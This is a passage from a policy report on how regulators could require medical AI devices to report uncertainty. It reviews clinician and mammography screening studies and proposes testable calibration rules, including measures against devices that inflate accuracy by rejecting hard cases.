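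A device can also withhold a doubtful result. Developers often estimate the benefit of withholding by assuming that clinicians will then decide as they would without the AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure, drawn from a pool of 45, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was contributing to each case.

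The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all of the AI's predictions or only the reliable ones. In place of an unreliable prediction, the second group saw the message "the model defers to you". The main results concern 28 predictions on which the AI was almost always wrong:

| What clinicians saw | Correct diagnoses | False positives | Missed diagnoses |
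|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% (56 to 75) | 27% (14 to 45) | 39% (30 to 48) |
| The wrong prediction | 56% (46 to 66) | 43% (26 to 62) | 44% (35 to 54) |
| A message that the AI had abstained | 64% (54 to 73) | 21% (10 to 37) | 46% (37 to 56) |

Abstention removed most of the harm that wrong predictions did to overall accuracy. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants gained most, because wrong predictions had misled them more than they misled physicians. But the pattern of errors changed, and clinicians missed 35 percent more treatments after an abstention than with no AI, a statistically significant increase. They also missed more diagnoses, although chance could explain that difference.

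Some clinicians may have taken an abstention by the AI as a sign that the disease was absent, though the researchers had tried to prevent this by making participants confirm that an abstention was not a prediction either way. Alternatively, the diseases for which the AI showed a prediction may have come to mind more easily. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained. Whatever the cause, extra missed treatments are a serious problem in acute respiratory failure, where delaying antibiotics can be dangerous. The same change might be acceptable for a condition in which unnecessary treatment does more harm.

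The researchers chose the abstentions by hand, knowing the right answers. A real device would show some wrong predictions and withhold some correct ones, so its benefit would probably be smaller. The cases without AI also always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected comparisons with them.

### What patients and other lay users understand

Research on lay users has mostly measured how much they rely on AI, which is only indirect evidence of understanding. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) summarises research on a skin cancer screening task. Users who saw the model's uncertainty as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100", adjusted their reliance more appropriately and were less inclined to favour evidence for what they already believed. The FDA's draft guidance uses a similar format in its sample summary for patients.

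The other study observed 17 lay people using a decision aid with and without uncertainty information. When they had this information, they reasoned more analytically and were less over-reliant on the AI. The study is one of the few to make this comparison directly, but it was qualitative and very small.

Someone can rely on an app less and still be unable to explain its numbers. The chest-pain patient, for example, could receive three correct figures: a 52 percent chance of reflux, a 30 percent chance of a dangerous cause, and a 5.6 percent risk of death or cardiac arrest. A patient who mistook the 30 percent for the risk of dying would be badly frightened, and one who noticed only the 52 percent might go home. Researchers would need to test understanding by asking patients what each figure means and what they would do next.

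### Do patients fare better?

The largest real-world study of referring doubtful cases, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 German breast screening sites. The software, made by Vara, tagged mammograms as normal if it predicted with high confidence that they showed no cancer. If it rated a mammogram highly suspicious, the radiologist read it first, and the software showed an alert only if the radiologist saw nothing wrong. It left the rest unmarked. Radiologists still read every mammogram and chose case by case whether to use the software.

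After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women either way. The radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms tagged as normal, 30 seconds for unmarked ones and 99 seconds for those with an alert. The researchers could not measure reading times without the software, so these figures don't show how much time it saved overall.

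The study was not randomised, and its results depend heavily on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, detection was only slightly higher with the software, at 6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000, and recalls were clearly higher, at 44.5 against 38.4. Radiologists tended to use the software for different kinds of mammogram, so the raw figures are misleading, but the adjusted figures are reliable only if the adjustment fully corrected for this. Some of the researchers also work for Vara. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become dangerous, so finding more of them is an uncertain benefit.

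The "normal" tag may also have made radiologists less watchful, but the evidence is weak. Among women whose mammograms the software rated normal, radiologists who could see the tag found cancer at a lower rate (20 in 154,891) than those who couldn't (25 in 107,164). With only 45 cancers and no randomisation, the lower rate may be due to chance or to differences between the groups. Radiologists who saw the tag also recalled slightly more of these women, which would be unexpected if the tag had made them less watchful.

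The Swedish MASAI trial provides stronger evidence about outcomes because researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening reduced the reading workload by 44 percent and found 29 percent more cancers.

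The trial's final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), reports on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. Interval cancers are a closer measure of what matters to patients than the number of cancers found at screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. Chance could easily produce this difference. HealthDay's word "noninferior", meaning not unacceptably worse, fits the result better than AusDoc's "cuts".

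Other studies of AI triage in breast screening are consistent with this. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that triage left cancer detection almost unchanged, at 1.02 times the standard rate (interval 0.98 to 1.07), and reduced recalls by 11 percent. Detection stayed steady partly because each research team set its threshold to keep its screening programme's existing sensitivity.

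The MASAI trial did not test uncertainty reporting, because the AI's score ranks mammograms by risk and does not measure how uncertain each risk estimate is. A mammogram that the software can't interpret well might score 5, and it would go to a single radiologist, just like one that scores 1.

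## How could regulators make uncertainty reporting explicit?

Regulators could change a few words of the joint principles, set a binding rule for every maker of one type of device, or choose something in between. The FDA already requires some manufacturers to report confidence intervals. Whichever option regulators choose, a new requirement would need to specify which kind of uncertainty it covers and how a reviewer could tell that a device has failed to meet it.

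| Route | Who can act | How it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Revised joint principles | The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA together | It would not; manufacturers could ignore them |
| Guidance | Each regulator alone | Reviewers could question an application that departs from it |
| Recognised technical standard | A standards body writes it and each regulator decides whether to accept it | Voluntary, but a company that declares conformity has to meet it |
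| Special controls | The FDA, for one device type at a time | Every class II device of that type has to comply |
| Conditions on change control plans or monitoring | Mainly the FDA; Health Canada through licence conditions | Usually only the maker of that device has to comply |

### Clearer principles and guidance

The simplest change would be to replace the phrase "confidence intervals associated with the provided outputs" with two items. The first could read "confidence intervals for each measure of performance", and the second "the uncertainty of each patient's result, or a statement that the manufacturer has not estimated it". The three regulators would have to agree on the text, but they would not need new legislation. Companies could still ignore the advice, but it would be clear which kinds of uncertainty it asks them to report.

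The IMDRF could make the same distinction when it finalises its April 2026 draft by adding calibration to its list of performance measures and uncertainty to its list of labelling elements. That would reach more countries, but the document would still not be binding.

Manufacturers would give more weight to final FDA guidance than to the draft. In the draft, the FDA already asks for confidence intervals around all performance estimates. To cover individual results, it could ask companies to describe the uncertainty of outputs in the labelling as well as in the application. It could also ask for a calibration plot for every device that displays a probability, whereas the draft mentions such a plot only as one possible method. Health Canada could similarly move its request for output uncertainty into its advice on labelling. The MHRA could write guidance for the approved bodies that assess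 most British devices.

Guidance can't anticipate every method, but American manufacturers can use the FDA's Q-Submission Program to get comments on their proposed tests before they apply. The draft encourages them to do this for new validation methods. However, other companies don't normally see the FDA's answers, so this would not give the industry a common rule.

### A technical standard

A standard could specify details that guidance usually leaves open, such as how many patients a calibration test needs and how large an error is acceptable. The IMDRF's draft lists standards on data quality, software quality, risk management and usability, but none has "uncertainty" or "calibration" in its title. A standards body could add a test to one of these, such as the specification for evaluating the quality of AI systems (ISO/IEC TS 25058), or write a new standard, but either could take several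 years.

Researchers have already proposed much of the content. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* recommends that studies report:

- a calibration curve with patients divided into ten groups by predicted probability
- the Brier score and the expected calibration error
- 95 percent confidence intervals for the main performance measures, from at least 1,000 bootstrap resamples
- calibration for each relevant subgroup, such as patients of one age group or scans from one type of scanner
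- for prediction sets, how often they contain the truth and how wide they are on average

The paper describes a lower Brier score as a sign of better calibration, which is not always true. Devices A and B in the earlier example were both perfectly calibrated but had different Brier scores. A standard that used the Brier score alone to test calibration could therefore fail a well-calibrated device. The list also has no pass marks, so a company could report every item, show that its device was badly calibrated, and still follow the recommendations.

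### A US rule that already requires confidence intervals

The FDA's rule for machine-learning software that takes measurements from medical images is an example of a binding requirement. On 28 September 2022, Caption Health asked the FDA to classify its ejection-fraction software, and the agency did so 149 days later, according to the Federal Register. The FDA listed the risks of this type of device and the controls for each. For example, it required testing and labelling to reduce the risk that an inaccurate measurement leads to the wrong treatment.

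The full terms are in the eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*. The eCFR is the online version of the US Code of Federal Regulations. The main terms on uncertainty and limitations are:

- **Test data.** The manufacturer must test the software on data that it did not use for development. The data must include enough patients from important groups to estimate performance, with confidence intervals, for each group.
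- **Results.** Besides the results and their confidence intervals, the labelling must cover the device's current performance, the test methods, the patients, and how cases were distributed across factors that could affect the results.
- **Limitations.** The rule gives poor images and certain groups of patients as examples of the possible failures that the labelling must describe, "as applicable".
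- **Changes.** The labelling must state that the device has a change control plan, describe each change and its evidence, give a version history, and explain how users will learn of changes.

These terms are binding but not very precise. The FDA sets no confidence level, maximum interval width or minimum number of patients. A company that reported a sensitivity of 90 percent with an interval from 60 to 98 percent would meet the labelling requirement, although a reviewer might object that it had tested too few people.

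The rule also does not require a range for each patient's result, but it lists the Bland–Altman plot as one example of a suitable performance measure. This plot shows the difference between the device's measurement and a reference measurement for each patient. Researchers usually mark the range that contains about 95 percent of the differences. In the earlier ejection-fraction example, that range was about 12 percentage points either way. The FDA could require manufacturers to state this range in the labelling.

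The FDA has used similar terms for other devices. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2200* reproduces a rule for indicators of cardiovascular status, which requires manufacturers to give the measurement performance of "all presented parameters, with appropriate confidence intervals". A 2025 rule in the eCFR covers imaging that measures iron in the liver. Doctors use these measurements to decide whether some patients need the drug deferasirox. The rule requires tests of bias, precision, repeatability and reproducibility. The labelling must give sensitivity and specificity but need not give the repeatability results, so a doctor may not learn how much the measurement varies between scans.

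Special controls apply to one device type at a time, so uncertainty reporting requirements vary. Makers of ejection-fraction software must publish confidence intervals, but the rule for sepsis software does not mention them. The FDA can most easily add such a requirement when it grants a De Novo request, because it is already writing the controls for that device type. For an existing type, it would have to change the regulation, normally after public notice and comment.

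### Conditions on changes and monitoring

A change control plan lets the FDA attach conditions to later versions of a device. The agency issued its final guidance on these plans in August 2025. A plan could require the manufacturer to repeat a calibration test before each update and to withhold any version that fails. A manufacturer that released a failed version would be acting outside its authorised plan.

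The same change control plan could let a company recalibrate its device for a new hospital. The IMDRF describes manufacturers adjusting a device's settings, or retraining its model on local data, to suit a particular site. It suggests that regulators could approve such changes in advance through a plan of this kind.

For a new device type, the FDA can also make a monitoring plan a special control, so that later manufacturers of that type need one too. The IMDRF suggests that manufacturers decide in advance how far performance can fall, overall and for relevant subgroups, before they investigate. A regulator could ask for a similar limit on calibration error. To check this, the manufacturer would need patients' outcomes, which it often depends on hospitals to provide. Monitoring would therefore be much easier for a device that predicts sepsis within 24 hours than for one that predicts heart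 disease within ten years.

### What researchers have proposed

In *Tackling prediction uncertainty in machine learning for healthcare*, Chua, Kim and colleagues (2023) argue that users should know both a model's general accuracy and how confident it is in each prediction. They distinguish uses that can tolerate some errors from those that can tolerate none. According to Massachusetts General Hospital's *Research Spotlight* (2023), the main danger is a wrong prediction that comes with high confidence or no sign of doubt. The hospital compares a safe system to a junior doctor who asks a senior colleague about a difficult case.

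A regulator could adopt this distinction by asking for stricter abstention rules where errors are most harmful. It could not test for "zero error", however, because even if a device makes no mistakes in 1,000 cases, the Wilson interval for its error rate runs from 0 to about 0.4 percent. The regulator would have to choose a maximum error rate and ask the manufacturer to show that the upper end of the interval is below it.

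Lechuga López and colleagues want benchmarks, meaning shared datasets and scoring methods, for calibration, detecting unfamiliar inputs and referring uncertain cases to people. A benchmark would let a reviewer compare two companies' devices on the same patients. If the test cases were public, developers could tune their models to them, so a regulator would need to keep some cases secret and replace them periodically.

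Humpherys and Jones propose six safeguards for devices whose results feed into a later estimate of risk. Each specifies what a developer should produce and what a reviewer should check:

1. **State what the numbers mean.** The developer defines the outcome, time period and population. The reviewer checks that nobody can confuse the probability of a diagnosis with the risk of a bad outcome.
2. **Choose a model for its probabilities.** The developer compares models with a measure such as the Brier score, not accuracy alone, and checks calibration for every possible diagnosis.
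3. **Validate the final risk.** The developer compares the calculated risk with what happened to patients, and tests whether a patient's other features change the risk within a diagnosis.
4. **Pass on enough information.** The device exports all the probabilities, the calculated risk, or a partial list that shows how much probability it leaves out.
5. **Count changed decisions.** The developer reports how often the most likely label and the weighted risk lead to different decisions.
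6. **Test users and repeat the checks after changes.** The reviewer looks at what users understand and decide, not which screen they prefer.

The fifth safeguard would be one of the easiest to require, because it needs no data on outcomes. Humpherys and Jones want separate figures for each direction of change. Suppose that, among 1,000 past patients, using the label alone would deny a scan to 30 people whose weighted risk justifies one, and give a scan to 10 whose weighted risk does not. Reporting only the total of 40 changed decisions would hide that 30 of them are potentially dangerous omissions.

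Validating the final risk is harder, since it requires outcome data from patients like those the device will serve. Humpherys and Jones say the evidence should be proportionate to the task and its consequences. Some of their safeguards would be of little use for a device that only measures the width of an artery.

### What a testable requirement looks like

The requirement "Manufacturers should communicate uncertainty" is not testable, because almost any statement would satisfy it. Requiring a stated risk to match the observed rate is closer to testable, but the regulator still has to define what counts as a match.

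Suppose a device estimates that each of 500 patients has a 20 percent risk of a heart attack. A doctor relying on that estimate would expect 100 heart attacks, but 140 patients have one. The observed rate is 28 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson interval of about 24 to 32 percent. The interval does not include 20 percent, so the stated risk fails this check.

A rule that failed a device only when the interval excluded the stated risk would have a serious flaw, because a device could pass simply because the company had tested too few people. If 14 of 50 patients had a heart attack, the observed rate would again be 28 percent, but the interval would run from about 17 to 42 percent, and the device would pass. The rule would also be too strict for very large tests. With 50,000 patients and an observed rate of 20.5 percent, the interval would be about 20.1 to 20.9 percent, so the device would fail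 over a difference that hardly matters.

A better rule would set a tolerance and require the whole interval to fall within it. If the tolerance were 5 percentage points, the interval for a stated risk of 20 percent would have to lie between 15 and 25 percent:

| Patients | Observed rate | 95% interval | Interval excludes 20%? | Whole interval within 15–25%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28% | 24 to 32% | Yes: fail | No: fail |
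| 50 | 28% | 17 to 42% | No: pass | No: fail |
| 50,000 | 20.5% | 20.1 to 20.9% | Yes: fail | Yes: pass |
| 500 | 20% | 17 to 24% | No: pass | Yes: pass |

This follows the same logic as the FDA's advice to compare the end of a confidence interval with a performance goal. It makes the manufacturer responsible for collecting enough data. Because the observed rate varies randomly, even a perfectly calibrated device would have only about a 60 percent chance of passing with 500 patients, compared with about 95 percent with 1,000.

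The regulator would have to set the tolerance to suit the decision. An error of five percentage points might be acceptable for a 20 percent risk, but not for a 1 percent risk when doctors act at 2 percent. The manufacturer would also have to define its risk groups before the test. Otherwise it could choose boundaries that hid the errors, for instance by combining a group whose risk was overestimated with one whose risk was underestimated.

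Ranges and prediction sets need a different test. If a company advertises 95 percent ranges for a measurement, a reviewer can count how many contain the true value. If 360 out of 400 do, the rate is 90 percent, with a confidence interval of about 87 to 93 percent, so the ranges are too narrow. The company could pass this test by making every range very wide, so a rule should also require it to report the average width.

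### Cost to small firms

A company that needs 1,000 patients with a stated risk near 20 percent might have to test 10,000 people if only a tenth of them fall into that group. A large manufacturer could absorb this cost more easily than a start-up. Monitoring devices after sale would add to the cost. CHAI's *The Regulation of Uncertainty* (2025) argues that developers and healthcare providers won't volunteer for this monitoring without four things from the FDA: a way to identify the riskiest systems, criteria for predicting when outputs will vary, an easy method of collecting data, and a way to pay for it. A mandate would remove the need for volunteers, but the monitoring would still need funding.

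The cost of reporting uncertainty depends on what the regulator requires. Reporting confidence intervals for performance costs almost nothing because it needs no new tests. A company can often test calibration on hospital records of past patients, which is cheaper than a new clinical trial. A regulator could limit the more expensive tests to devices whose errors can cause serious harm.

Exempting devices that don't display a probability would also reduce costs, but it would encourage companies to hide useful numbers. A small firm could avoid the test by replacing "48 percent" with "no disease detected". To prevent this, the regulator could ask for evidence on the underlying probability whether or not users see it, and require companies to say plainly when a device does not show how certain a result is.

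### False precision

A range can make a doubtful result look more scientific than it is, especially if its stated coverage no longer holds for new patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, also warns of this. For example, a "95 percent" range might contain the true value for only 80 percent of patients at a new hospital, and doctors there couldn't tell this from the screen.

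Because of this problem, a regulator should require evidence that the ranges work, and not just their display. Leaving out the range would not solve the problem, because a single figure such as "42 percent" suggests even more precision. The labelling could state where and when the manufacturer checked the ranges, and a hospital with different patients could repeat the check before relying on them. The review also recommends that models detect patients whose characteristics the developers' data covered poorly. A device could then withhold the range for such a patient instead of showing an untested one.

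### Alert fatigue

If a device warns users too often, they may ignore the warnings. The IMDRF's draft lists alert fatigue as an example of information overload, and separately lists "verification fatigue", which could arise if a device repeatedly prompted users to check its output.

Regulators can require manufacturers to report uncertainty without requiring more alerts. A device can show a probability beside its result without interrupting anyone, and the labelling should give confidence intervals for performance. Where a warning is useful, the regulator could ask how often it appears and how often it is justified. Suppose a hospital runs 200 scans a day through a device that gets ten of them wrong. If the device warns about 20 scans, including six of the wrong ones, 14 warnings are unnecessary. With a stricter threshold, it might warn about ten scans, including four of the wrong ones. That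 would reduce the unnecessary warnings to six but miss two more errors. Which setting is better depends on how serious the errors are. The manufacturer should test both with users, because experiments have shown that even a message saying the AI has abstained can change users' decisions in unexpected ways.

### No agreed method for free text

There is no accepted way to put a reliable probability on each sentence of an AI-written radiology report. Requiring such probabilities now could lead companies to display numbers with little meaning, such as confidence levels generated by the model itself.

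But reporting performance uncertainty does not require such a method. If radiologists check 200 reports and find a serious error in ten, the error rate is 5 percent, with a Wilson interval of about 3 to 9 percent. A regulator could require that rate and interval today, along with the definition of a serious error and a measure of how often the radiologists disagreed.

A regulator could also test what the software does without prescribing how it works. For example, a reviewer could ask how often the software gives a different diagnosis when it reads the same scan again, and how often it names a disease when the scan is too poor to support any diagnosis. If the manufacturer chose to label reports as "high confidence" or "low confidence", it would have to show that the high-confidence reports contained fewer errors.

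### Gaming by abstention

The two skin-disease apps in the FDA's draft guidance show how a device can look more accurate by refusing difficult cases. Both use the same diagnostic model, but app A rejects more photos than app B. The draft gives no figures, but suppose each company tests its app on the same 100 people with the disease:

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Photos rejected | 20 | 0 |
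| Photos accepted | 80 | 100 |
| Cases found | 74 | 85 |
| Sensitivity among accepted photos | 92.5% (85 to 97) | 85% (77 to 91) |
| Share of all 100 cases found | 74% (65 to 82) | 85% (77 to 91) |

App A finds 11 fewer people with the disease, but it looks better if the companies advertise only sensitivity among accepted photos. The confidence interval does not reflect these missed cases, because it describes only the 80 photos that the app accepted.

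The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and a worst-case figure, which assumes that the model would have got all of those cases wrong. For app A, the worst-case figure is 74 percent. A regulator could require both figures for any device that can abstain.

The worst-case figure may understate the benefit of a device that abstains appropriately. If app A sends the 20 rejected people to a dermatologist who finds the disease in 18 of them, the app and the dermatologist together find 92 cases out of 100. If those people do nothing, the total stays at 74. The manufacturer should also explain what happens after a rejection and, where possible, measure the result.

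An app can also reject photos from some groups of patients much more often than from others. Suppose 30 of the 100 people have dark skin, and app A rejects 12 of their photos and eight from the other 70 people. The rejection rates are then 40 percent and about 11 percent, but the overall rate of 20 percent would not show this difference.
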